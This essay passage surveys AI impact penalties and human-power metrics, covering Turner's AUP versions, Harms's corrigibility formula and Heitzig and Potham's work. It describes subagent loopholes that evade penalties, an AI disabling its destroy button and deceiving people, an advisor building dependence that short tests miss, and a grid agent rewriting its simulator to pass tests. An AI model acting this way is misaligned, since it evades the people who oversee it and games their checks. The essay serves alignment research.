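Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability, thought the exceptions might be the main danger. Her example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill nearly everyone without making the AI better at designing viruses. A penalty on gaining power would discourage this AI from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic.

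The second claim also draws support from Turner's theorems on power, which have critics too. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such results and argues that Turner's theorems face them.

If the conjecture is right, designers don't have to know what people value. They only need an agent that achieves its goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and gave 85% to the claim that, if it holds, such an agent would not cause a catastrophe. He was most doubtful about turning the idea into mathematics, giving only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

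### Measuring ability at the agent's own goal

Turner began with a version of AUP whose only auxiliary goal is survival, worth 1 point whenever the agent is switched on. Survival is a good proxy for power because hoarding resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all help an agent survive.

A clever agent could still get around the repaired penalty by building a machine that monitors its behavior. If the agent ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, the machine limits its chances of survival to their original level. Otherwise, the machine leaves it alone. AUP measures power as if the agent had switched to pursuing survival, so the measured power doesn't change. Since the agent never actually switches, it can gain as much power as it likes. Armstrong's subagent worked in the same way, by responding to a change of goal that never happened.

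Turner's first change was to drop the auxiliary goal and measure the agent's ability at its own task:

R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Q(s, a) is now the task score the agent could expect if it took action a and then pursued its task perfectly. An agent seeks power to do better at R, so Turner penalized gains in its ability to do so. A machine that held down the agent's ability at R would take away the only benefit it sought from power.

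One might object that the agent no longer maximizes R. It maximizes R minus a penalty, and perhaps its prospects on that combined score could soar while its prospects on R appeared to stay put. Turner ruled this out with an inequality:

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) for every state s

V_R(s) is the best total task score attainable from state s, and V_AUP(s) is the best total score after penalties. The penalty is never negative, so no plan can score higher with it than without it, and V_AUP(s) is therefore at most V_R(s). Turner concluded that designers could keep V_AUP low by keeping V_R low.

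The inequality is correct, but the penalty limits the difference between acting and waiting a turn, not V_R itself. Suppose the agent could get 90% of the highest possible task score whether it acts now or waits. Its penalty is then zero, and the inequality allows V_AUP to be as high as 90%. An agent can therefore escape the penalty by making waiting look as good as acting.

### Changes to reward, scale and direction

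As a side effect, the new formula penalized the agent for earning any reward, because Q(s, a) includes the reward collected on the current turn. Turner's second change removed that reward from the comparison. Let F(a) be the task score the agent could expect from the next turn onward after action a. The penalty then depends on F(a) − F(∅), so the agent can collect any reward within reach without penalty as long as its expected future score stays the same.

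Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if taking as much reward as possible in a single turn is safe. The formula also discourages ordinary planning. If the shop agent restocks its shelves today to sell more next week, it earns nothing today and improves its prospects, which is what the formula penalizes. When a reader raised this kind of problem, Turner agreed that the formula might not be quite right.

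The third change was to the denominator. Turner thought that an agent might get from 50% to 90% of the best possible score by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but that getting from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power away from people. Dividing by Q(s, ∅) shrinks the penalty as the agent's prospects improve, when it should grow. It also leaves the penalty negligible when shutdown is still a few turns away, which is the weakness that rollouts were meant to fix.

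Turner therefore divided by the expected score the agent would lose by waiting a turn, V(s) − Q(s, ∅), where V(s) is the score it could expect if it acted as well as possible. Suppose an agent could expect 0.95 by acting now and 0.94 by waiting a turn, with no reward on the current turn and almost no discounting. Its penalty would be λ × 0.01/0.94, or about 1% of λ, under the old scaling and λ × 0.01/0.01, or all of λ, under the new one.

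A reader found that an agent could exploit this by arranging a turn on which waiting would severely damage its prospects. The denominator would then be large, so the penalty for other gains on that turn would be small. For example, if waiting would lower the agent's prospects by 0.5, it could improve them by 0.05 for a penalty of only a tenth of λ. The reader imagined an agent giving up distant galaxies to get total control of the Milky Way at a reduced penalty. Turner replied that the danger depended on how far apart reasonable and catastrophic plans were, and that researchers could partly test this by experiment.

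Finally, Turner stopped penalizing decreases. An agent that settles for a modest plan often lets better opportunities pass, and designers don't want to discourage that. The last version is

R(s, a) − λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Dropping the penalty on decreases also gave up the half of AUP that Armstrong found subagents couldn't defeat, at least under the inaction baseline. Krakovna objected that the new version could not prevent side effects even in principle, whereas the original could.

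### The off-switch test

Turner tested the last version on the gridworld where an agent can disable its off-switch and compared it with the original penalty without rollouts. The original failed for every λ up to 1, because the agent disabled the switch and finished the level. Disabling the switch incurred almost no penalty. The only sizable penalty, about λ, came from finishing the level, which ended the game and left nothing to attain on the auxiliary goals. Finishing also earned 1 point, so the plan was worth about 1 − λ.

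The last version failed only for λ up to 0.125. It penalizes the steps that lead to finishing the level, but not finishing itself. On any turn when the agent takes its best action and earns no immediate reward, the numerator and denominator are almost equal, so the penalty is about λ. If eight such turns come before the reward of 1, the plan is worthwhile only when 8λ is less than 1, meaning λ is below 0.125.

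This is a real improvement, but the agent would receive the same penalty for eight turns toward watering a plant as for eight turns toward seizing a power station, if each was its best plan. The penalty therefore measures how closely the agent follows its best plan, whether or not that plan involves much power.

Krakovna suspected that such an agent would either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on λ. The off-switch test can't rule this out, because an agent that does nothing also passes it. She considered one gridworld far too little evidence and proposed a test with three possible behaviors: putting a strawberry on a plate, putting it there while taking over the world, and doing nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behavior for some range of λ, while under a bad one the agent would go straight from doing nothing to taking over the world as λ fell.

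Turner's plan for choosing λ relies on such a range. Designers would start with λ very high and lower it slowly until the agent did something useful. He proved that this avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans incur a sufficiently larger penalty than reasonable ones. Suppose a reasonable plan scores 0.5 with a penalty of 1 before weighting, and a catastrophic plan scores 1 with a penalty of 10. The reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing once λ falls below 0.5, but the catastrophic plan does so only below 0.1, so the designers can stop before λ gets that low.

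A loophole can reverse that order. If the agent finds a way to cut the catastrophic plan's penalty from 10 to 0.5, that plan becomes worthwhile when λ falls to 2, long before the reasonable one does. The first useful action the designers see the agent take would then be part of the catastrophic plan.

### A subagent that waits for its maker

Armstrong described such a loophole in private correspondence, which Turner published with the last version. A reader named Ofer had raised the same problem earlier. Doing nothing still incurs no penalty, so the agent only has to avoid improving its own measured prospects while it builds the subagent.

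Armstrong's agent does this by controlling when the subagent starts the task. Suppose construction takes five turns. The agent first programs the subagent to check which turn it is once it is built. If it is ready on turn 5, it restrains the agent for one turn and starts the task on turn 6. If it is ready on turn 6, it starts the task immediately. At every stage of construction, continuing and pausing for a turn therefore lead to the same starting turn and expected task score, so F(a) equals F(∅) and the penalty is zero.

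The agent has to arrange this tie carefully. If no action were better than pausing, the denominator would also be zero, and under Turner's rule the agent would then do nothing. So some other action must be slightly better than building the subagent. This fits Armstrong's assumption that building it is close to the best plan for the task.

Turner had expected the change to the agent's own goal to prevent such tricks. He reasoned that a subagent that kept the penalty at zero would have to keep the agent from getting better at its task, which would defeat the purpose of building the subagent. But a reply to his post pointed out that the formula compares only the first agent's actions. The subagent can cripple the first agent, so that none of its actions makes any difference, and then pursue the task without restraint. The first agent still gets its reward, because R counts what the subagent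 achieves.

Armstrong illustrated the underlying problem with the agent that locks its own steering. An agent that can restrict its future actions can change what the formula compares. Turner largely agreed with this diagnosis and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that the problem was somewhat more likely than not to have no clean solution, though he hadn't yet thought hard about it.

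### An agent with perfect foresight

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the idea behind the formula. In Turner's series, an event has an impact on an agent if it changes how well the agent expects to do. An agent that predicts everything perfectly, in a world without chance, never changes its expectations. If its best plan is to buy a rival in three years, its expected score already includes the benefits on the first day, so the score doesn't rise when the purchase goes through. Taken literally, a penalty for becoming more able to achieve its goal would never apply to such an agent.

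Auxiliary goals avoid this problem because the agent isn't pursuing them, so its prospects of achieving them change as it carries out its plan. Shah considered them quite a good proxy for power, though one that an agent could game. He thought Turner's first change had lost most of that advantage. The new formula gives a positive penalty only because it compares the agent's plan with a turn of inaction, and Shah expected the effect of that comparison to vary a lot between environments. The result looked to him like an instruction to pursue R but not long-term R, and he preferred simpler methods of limiting how hard an agent optimizes.

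Turner answered that the everyday idea of power refers to opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. In that sense, an agent that gains a lot of money gains power, even if it always knew it would. Shah replied that if human intuition can settle the matter, "be nice" is also a solution to AI alignment. He did accept that researchers have more hope of defining power without mentioning humans than of defining niceness that way.

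They also disagreed about whether it makes sense to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month but not to increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah thought this was clear only because Turner had listed what the manager couldn't do. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, lengthen the working day, or switch to a steel supplier whose product caused fewer defects, and what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but still felt that the idea had some merit. Shah's questions are a serious objection, because Turner needs a general distinction between doing a task and becoming able to do it, and in the factory example he had to draw that distinction himself by listing specific prohibitions.

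### Turner's later assessments

Even at the end of the 2020 series, Turner was not very excited about using such penalties to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research mainly because it had made ideas like power and impact less confusing. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that September, he gave several reasons for his doubts. If designers could set an agent's permitted impact with a knob, competition would push them to turn it up, and a single developer who turned it too far could cause a disaster. The approach also did nothing about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal. And he had come to think that maximizing an objective was the wrong way to describe how a safe advanced AI should work.

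Turner had also become less confident about the role of inaction in the formula. In 2020 he had thought the choice of ∅ hardly mattered and that a random action would probably do. Filan asked him about an example from Krakovna's work, in which a robot opens a door to leave a house and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for closing the door. Turner said he didn't yet know how to avoid this while keeping the baseline's advantages, and that he wanted to understand what makes an inaction policy good.

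Turner has since added a warning at the top of the 2020 post that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he calls a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI. He now thinks that reward changes a system during training and need not become the system's goal. If so, the formula and its loopholes don't directly describe trained systems, though they still apply to an agent that actually searches for the plan with the highest score.

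### What a record of repairs can show

Turner noticed that people kept announcing that some problem doomed AUP, and the problem kept turning out to be a design choice he could change. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successful repairs, for example, the chance that the next flaw is repairable would be 5/6. Armstrong replied, partly in jest, that the same rule supported him, because he kept finding ways to break impact measures that people said would work. If he had broken four, the chance that the next one breaks would also be 5/6.

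These two predictions are compatible, because every flaw in a formula might be repairable while every repaired version still contains another. Turner would then be right about the research and Armstrong about the danger, since a capable agent would exploit whichever version its designers had given it.

Turner removed penalties on harmless behavior by ignoring immediate reward and decreases. As he says, those penalties came from repairable design choices, but neither change made evasion any harder. The move to the agent's own goal and the new denominator were attempts to prevent evasion, and on that the record favors the critics. The move to the agent's own goal stopped the machine that watched for survival-seeking, but Armstrong got a subagent past the new penalty just by changing the timetable. The new denominator made the agent much less likely to resist shutdown in one gridworld, but it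 also gave the agent a new way to gain power with little penalty.

The same flaw kept returning because all of Turner's versions still depend on the agent's future options, the feature that Armstrong blamed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Laplace's rule treats each repair as a separate trial, but all four repairs kept this feature, so they give little evidence about whether a designer could remove it.

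They don't show that the problem is insoluble either. Turner thought the flaw's survival was some evidence that it was hard to fix, but not strong evidence. Armstrong admitted that he couldn't turn his general skepticism into a formal argument, and that he was surprised by how well the penalty on lost power had held up. The search has also been limited, since only a few people have worked on one family of formulas for a year or two.

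A proof could decide between the two readings. Turner's would be much stronger if someone found a formula for which low measured power guarantees low actual power, even when the agent can build subagents and restrict itself. If someone proved that no penalty based on future options can give that guarantee, the critics would be right about this whole family of penalties. Without a proof, researchers could run Krakovna's strawberry test with the parts for a subagent within the agent's reach. They could also compare how hard each new version is to break. If the repairs are working, attackers should need increasingly rare circumstances or entirely new ideas, but Armstrong needed neither to break Turner's last version.

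## Measuring human power instead of the agent's

Armstrong's robots avoided Turner's penalties by changing what they themselves could do later. Some researchers therefore measure how much power people keep. If the shop agent builds a subagent that takes over the rival shop, the agent's own abilities may look unchanged, but the rival's owner can do less than before. The owner loses as much whether the agent used money, persuasion or a second machine, so designers might not have to list the methods an agent could use. Such a measure would also count Krakovna's laboratory accident, in which an escaped virus takes power from nearly everyone without giving any to the AI.

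*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* gives another reason to protect people's ability to act. It argues that alignment research has focused on representing human values accurately and has neglected that values change. An AI could change what people want, satisfy them completely, and still leave them with less control.

In the objective R − λM, a designer could define M as the human power that the agent's plan destroys. The two proposals below go further and make human power the goal itself. Either way, the agent's score depends on a computed measure of human power. The question is whether a strong optimizer can raise that measure without giving people any real power.

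### Harms's formula

An AI system is corrigible if it helps people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in an agenda called CAST that developers should aim for corrigibility alone. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes the result as a model whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Harms also tried to define power mathematically.

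On this measure, a person has power when her values shape what happens through her actions. In Harms's example, a queen named Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favorite food 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power over her diet is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her tastes from her body language, she gets pizza at every meal, but her power is zero because her actions make no difference.

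The general formula is

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the situation, including how the AI behaves, and v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution that favors simple ones. For a person whose real values are v′, d is the outcome if they act as someone with values v would, and d′ is the outcome if they act on v′. Both outcomes are scored using v, and E is the average over all the draws.

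The first term is high if the world responds to what people do, even when an action doesn't fit the person's actual values. Harms subtracted the second term so that a score of zero means no power. The distribution has to stay fixed because otherwise an AI could raise the score by making people's actual values more random.

### A policy that scores well by ruining everything

In November 2025 Harms reported a serious flaw. Suppose a person is equally likely to want a park or a library on a vacant lot, and asks the AI for one of them. An outcome scores 1 under a value it satisfies and 0 under one it doesn't. The AI can also ruin everything, which scores −10 under both.

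An obedient AI builds whatever the person asks for. A ruinous AI obeys when the request differs from what the person really wants, and ruins everything when the two match. The formula then gives these results:

| v | v′ (the person's real values) | Obedient AI: v(d) − v(d′) | Ruinous AI: v(d) − v(d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Park | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Park | Library | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
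| Library | Park | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Library | Library | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the second row, the person wants a library. If she asks for a park, the ruinous AI builds one, which scores 1 by v. If she asks for the library she wants, it ruins everything, which scores −10. Subtracting −10 adds ten points to measured power. If ruin scored −1,000, the ruinous AI's measured power would be 500.5, so the formula rewards the AI for making the ruin as bad as possible.

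Only the matching case happens in practice, because real people act on the values they have, so someone who wants a library asks for a library. This AI obeys only the mismatched requests, which exist only inside the calculation, as a comparison. In the first and last rows, where v and v′ are the same, the ruin appears in both terms and cancels out, so it doesn't lower the AI's score. Harms concluded that an agent maximizing the formula would abandon its corrigibility, seize control and make the world terrible by the standards of as many likely values as it could.

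The ruinous policy requires the AI to have some way of knowing what the person wants other than the request. If the request is its only evidence, obeying is the best it can do in this example. A weak system might therefore behave well under the formula, while a system that knew people better would have a reason to follow the ruinous policy.

### Harms's possible fixes

The simplest fix is to drop the second term and maximize E[v(d)]. Obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores −4.5. But Harms saw a new problem, since an AI given an ambiguous request would fall back on whatever is best under typical or simple values. If having more resources is better under most of those values, the AI might gather power for itself until the person's wishes became clear, though it would still have a reason to help the person express them.

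The other fix keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, v*, for the person in the second term. The request in that term comes from v′ while the person's real values are v*, so the two no longer always match. In the park example, obedience scores 0.5 and the ruinous policy only 0.25. But because of the minus sign, the formula can still favor a harmful policy. Suppose the AI could satisfy each request in a way that scored −10 by the other value, such as building the park and burning every book in town. That policy would score 5.5 under the repaired formula. Harms thought this repair made the formula more complicated without really capturing what power means, and preferred to discard the formalism.

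Harms came close to the problem in 2024, observing in the original text that the AI could raise measured power by making worlds arranged for one set of values look bad by another, but left the matter for further thought. Harms reasoned that the AI would see only v′ in the second term and so couldn't work against v in particular. That is correct, but the AI doesn't have to target any particular values to produce an outcome that is terrible by nearly all of them.

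The flaw became apparent when Harms worked through a toy problem at another researcher's request. No earlier reader had pointed it out, few had checked the mathematics, and Harms knew of no colleague at MIRI who had examined it closely. Four rows of arithmetic are enough to show the flaw once someone looks at the right case. An optimizer that evaluated every policy under the formula would have compared these two policies without insight.

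Another weakness is that the formula uses a fixed distribution of values, so an AI could brainwash someone without lowering her measured power. Harms therefore multiplied the power an AI adds by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as people's values move away from what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms noted in the original text that this factor would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with people. A reader added that it would also stop the AI from protecting people from manipulation by others. Harms agreed that the factor was inadequate and suggested comparing values over one short step at a time, which would reduce the problem. Harms still considers corrigibility a promising target, but not in the form of this equation.

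### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take a different approach that doesn't subtract one human value from another. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about, such as "there is a park on the lot". The AI doesn't try to find out which goal a person actually has. For every goal on a long list, it estimates the probability that the person would succeed if she pursued it. The person's power, in bits, is

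W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + …)

where V₁ is the probability of reaching the first goal, V₂ the second, and so on. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. Any exponent above 1 has this effect, and Heitzig and Potham used 2 in their experiment.

| The person's situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Can bring about any of eight outcomes for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| Can bring about either of two outcomes for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
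| Can choose between two coin tosses with different prizes, four in all | 1 | 0 bits |
| Faces four equally likely outcomes and can't influence them | ¼ | −2 bits |

The probabilities also depend on how well people make decisions. In the AI's model, a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. A parameter β sets how reliably she chooses better actions. She also has fixed beliefs about how other people will behave, which may reflect social norms.

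Finally, the modeled person assumes that the AI will do the worst thing its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the AI a reason to make promises, not because they consider it realistic. Suppose an AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the AI just does one of the tasks, the person's power is 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't say which button means which task, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, her power approaches 1 bit, provided she is likely to press the right one.

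To combine people's power, the AI uses

U = −(2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + …)^1.1

Each person's term shrinks as that person's power grows, so the least powerful people matter most. Two people with 3 bits each give a sum of 0.25 inside the brackets, while one with 5 bits and one with 1 bit give about 0.53, which is worse. Reducing someone from 1 bit to 0, which takes away their last choice between two options, adds 0.5 to the sum. The AI can't make up for that by giving more power to another person who already has at least 1 bit, because that person's term was at most 0.5. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the AI from trading power now for power later too freely. The AI adds up U over time, with later moments counting for less, and usually but not always picks the action with the best total. Heitzig and Potham chose this softer maximization partly in case the measure omits something important.

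### Incentives the metric creates

Much of the resulting behavior looks desirable. When each option leads to a different goal, an AI maximizing this metric would offer a person about e^β − 1 options, because more would cause too many mistakes. For a person with β = 3, that is about 19 options. The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. In one small model, where a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks twice before acting. It would usually split resources equally, and it would follow social norms where they help people reach their goals.

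Heitzig and Potham also tested the metric in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. They trained a robot to increase the person's power over time, without telling it which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior, but the robot had few ways to do harm.

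Measuring human power can also give an AI an incentive to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a one-in-three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. Someone who expects the other to cooperate should therefore refuse, and someone who expects a refusal should cooperate. An AI can raise the metric by making both believe, falsely, that the other will refuse, because both then cooperate and each has a 75% chance of success.

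In another example, a robot opens boxes of switches, each controlling some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The robot gives the person those switches and moves on to the next box, keeping the rest because handing them over would waste time. The person's power rises with every box, but the robot's rises faster. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped the remaining switches, the robot flips them itself.

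The AI might also refuse to let people destroy it. Suppose a person could reach 100 goals with its help, and each turn she has a 1% chance of pressing a pause button and a 1% chance of pressing a destroy button. The AI will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button. It will disable both only if she could do almost nothing without it. If the chance of her pressing the destroy button is only 0.1%, the AI will enable both buttons, provided she could reach at least about 92 of the 100 goals alone. Under this metric, an off switch is just one more option for the person, and it may be worth less than the options the AI provides.

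### Errors in the agent's world model

Every probability in the metric comes from the AI's model of the world. The model supplies the list of people, their possible goals, the consequences of each action and how people make decisions. Measured human power is therefore the power people would have if the model were right.

In the menu example, overestimating β can lead the AI to offer too many options. Suppose the AI's estimate of β is 3 and it offers 19 options, but the person's real β is 2. The AI predicts that she will choose correctly about 53% of the time and computes her power as 2.4 bits. She actually chooses correctly 29% of the time and has about 0.7 bits of power. With six options, she would have had 1.1 bits.

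The optimizer's curse makes such errors worse, this time by favoring plans for which the model overestimates people's power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. The German banks had a similar opportunity to skew their estimates when they assessed the risk of their own loans. The danger is smaller if designers train the world model only to predict accurately and keep the agent from influencing it, because training then doesn't reward the model for making the agent's plans look better than they are. The agent can still search for plans about which such a model happens to be wrong.

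Even a correct description of the world may not give a single value for a person's power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person's estimate of how good an option is depends on how likely she is to choose it again later, which depends on her estimate. At one value of β, the equations have three solutions, in which she picks the better option 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. Her measured power depends on which solution the algorithm finds. Heitzig and Potham show that the solution is unique in worlds where no situation ever repeats.

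In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give the formula a stronger justification. They list requirements for a measure of individual power, for example that unreachable goals don't count and that power adds up across independent parts of life. They prove that the only measure meeting all of them is the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, each raised to an exponent above 1. The new version takes the model of human behavior as given instead of deriving it. The proof establishes how to combine the probabilities, but designers still have to obtain them, and the proof doesn't protect against errors in them.

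### People the measure leaves out

Some measures of human power cover only the person the AI is supposed to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, first released in November 2025) studies the effect on a bystander. The paper measures a person's power by her influence, meaning how much knowing her next three moves reveals about the state of the world afterward. A trained assistant disempowers the bystander if her influence, averaged over time, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

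They generated 400 small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each world they trained one assistant to increase the user's influence and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of worlds in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
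|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the less capable assistants, with no significant difference in the first two rows, but very different results for the most capable ones. An assistant pursuing the user's goal had a reason to freeze the bystander whenever she might get in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other assistant had less reason to do so because the calculation of the user's influence already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Greater capability made matters much worse when the assistant pursued the user's goal and better under the other objective. This counts against the rule that stronger agents always do more harm through whatever their objective omits.

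The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One stayed on the bystander's goal, and another blocked a narrow passage. In some worlds, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there.

An obvious remedy is to count everyone's influence. In a further test by Yang and colleagues, an assistant trained only on the user's influence disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 worlds. An assistant trained on the sum of both people's influence increased the bystander's influence in 52% of those 106 worlds and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The assistant also had to know who the bystander was and what actions she could take, which is easy in a grid with three occupants but may be impossible in a city. Heitzig and Potham's metric would count a bystander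 only if their AI's model included her, and would then give her extra weight if she had little power.

### Power lost through advice

A measure can also go wrong by checking people's power at the wrong time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, studies an AI that can only talk. At any moment the person follows its advice some fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes according to

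next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much a message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

The paper defines her power by the best result she could guarantee through her own choices, for each goal she might have, if the advisor gave the worst possible advice. It proves that increasing ε never raises this guarantee and can lower it, whatever her goal, as long as the advisor can recommend anything she could have chosen herself.

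Now suppose the advisor's reward is the person's approval. In the paper's numerical example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer and earns 0.1 points less approval. The first such message raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round because people who rely on an advisor question it less. If each round counts for 95% of the one before and reliance doesn't fade, those later gains add up to 0.19 points, so sending the message increases the advisor's total reward. The advisor's best strategy is to keep building dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and then give plain answers forever.

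Whether the advisor builds dependence depends on the length of the session. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from the first message add up to just under 0.1, so the advisor never builds dependence. In a session of 16 rounds, they add up to just over 0.1, so it does. An evaluator who tested the advisor only in short sessions would not see this behavior.

Checking ε once at launch also fails, because the advisor's later messages change it. Checking every message for harmful advice doesn't help either, since a message can build the person's reliance while recommending what she was already going to do. The paper proves that, if the relationship goes on long enough, no bound based only on reliance at launch can rule out her losing almost all of what she can guarantee.

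Two other safeguards give partial protection. A permanent cap on ε limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose from that point on, but the proved limit is loose. With the 95% discount, it is useful only if the cap is below 5%. Erasing the advisor's influence at regular intervals removes the incentive to build dependence if the intervals are short enough. It doesn't limit influence within a session, so someone who starts out very trusting can still lose a lot. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of bad advice she has already followed or restores skills she has lost through lack of practice.

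These results are theorems and calculations about a deliberately simple model, not observations of people. The model leaves out people who use advice to form better plans of their own. But the results show that a measure of human power would have to be recomputed throughout a relationship to detect this kind of loss.

### Where the gap moves

Heitzig and Potham's metric would treat the same reliance differently. It computes what a person can achieve given how the AI plans to behave. If good advice lets her reach 16 goals for certain and she could reach only two without it, her power is 4 bits, and complete dependence on the AI doesn't lower it. If the metric instead counted only what she could guarantee against a hostile advisor, her power might be no more than 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognize the problem and suggest making the AI assume that at every step it has a small chance of starting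 to act at random or turning against human power. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too much.

The same feature explains why the robot can keep its switches. As long as its model predicts that it will use them harmlessly, keeping them doesn't lower anyone's measured power. The metric counts power that the AI uses against people, or that the model predicts it will use against them, but not power held in reserve, which designers wanted AUP to limit.

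Measuring human power can therefore detect some effects that measuring the agent's power misses. Armstrong's subagent kept the penalty low by leaving the first agent's own abilities unchanged. If the subagent then took over a supplier's business, the supplier could reach fewer goals, and an accurate model would reflect that without a definition of a subagent. The same would be true if the boulder blocked someone's way.

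But the gap between measured and actual power now comes from how the designers describe people. They have to specify which people count, what those people might want and how well they choose. They also have to decide whether to judge people's prospects by the AI's expected behavior or by its worst behavior. Even if the designers get all of this right, people who have come to want what suits the AI can score as highly as they did before their wants changed.

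A designer could combine the two approaches by rewarding human power and penalizing the agent's own. The penalty would cover the robot's hoard of switches, and the reward would discourage a subagent from taking over the supplier's business. Both could still miss an independent subagent that gained great power and held it in reserve, because the first agent's abilities wouldn't change and no one would have lost anything yet. Heitzig and Potham's assumed malfunction might expose it, but only if the designers also applied the assumption to the subagent, which would again require defining what a subagent is.

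## How much information a safe objective would need

Power is a means to other ends. It matters because of what its holder might do with it, which is why designers penalize an agent's power and why Heitzig and Potham want an AI to increase people's power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which a reward function that even slightly confuses means with ends makes an agent perform badly by people's real standards.

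Designers could respond by putting more information about what people want into the objective. In separate work from March 2026, the same three researchers proved a lower bound, in bits, on how much of this information an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimize it.

### An agent that maintains a power grid

The researchers give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could prohibit this plan once they noticed it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures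 to list in advance.

In the model, an outcome is the whole sequence of observations that follows the agent's deployment. For the grid, that means every request, sensor reading and log entry. The true reward is what each outcome is worth to the designers, with a maximum of 1. The proxy reward is the score the designers give the agent. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

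A designer who knew nothing about people's preferences could still choose a policy for the agent, such as doing nothing. This uninformed policy is fairly safe because the grid keeps working under its human managers. Even random actions would probably do little harm, since it takes skill to get a code change accepted. The designer could instead give the agent an uninformed objective, a goal chosen without any information about preferences. A capable agent would pursue that goal very effectively, and the researchers expect the result to be far worse than if it had done nothing. They set a safety threshold between these two levels and treat performance as catastrophic if it falls below the threshold on average, across all the environments and preferences the designers consider possible.

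### From naming one good outcome to the bound

The theorem measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the proxy reward reduces uncertainty about the true one. If the true reward is equally likely to be any of eight functions, a proxy that identifies the right one carries 3 bits, and a proxy that rules out half of them carries 1 bit. A million lines of code unrelated to preferences would carry 0 bits.

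The researchers explain the bound with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,024 is safe. Naming a safe one takes 10 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. If the agent could always bring about the outcome the designers named, 10 bits would be enough.

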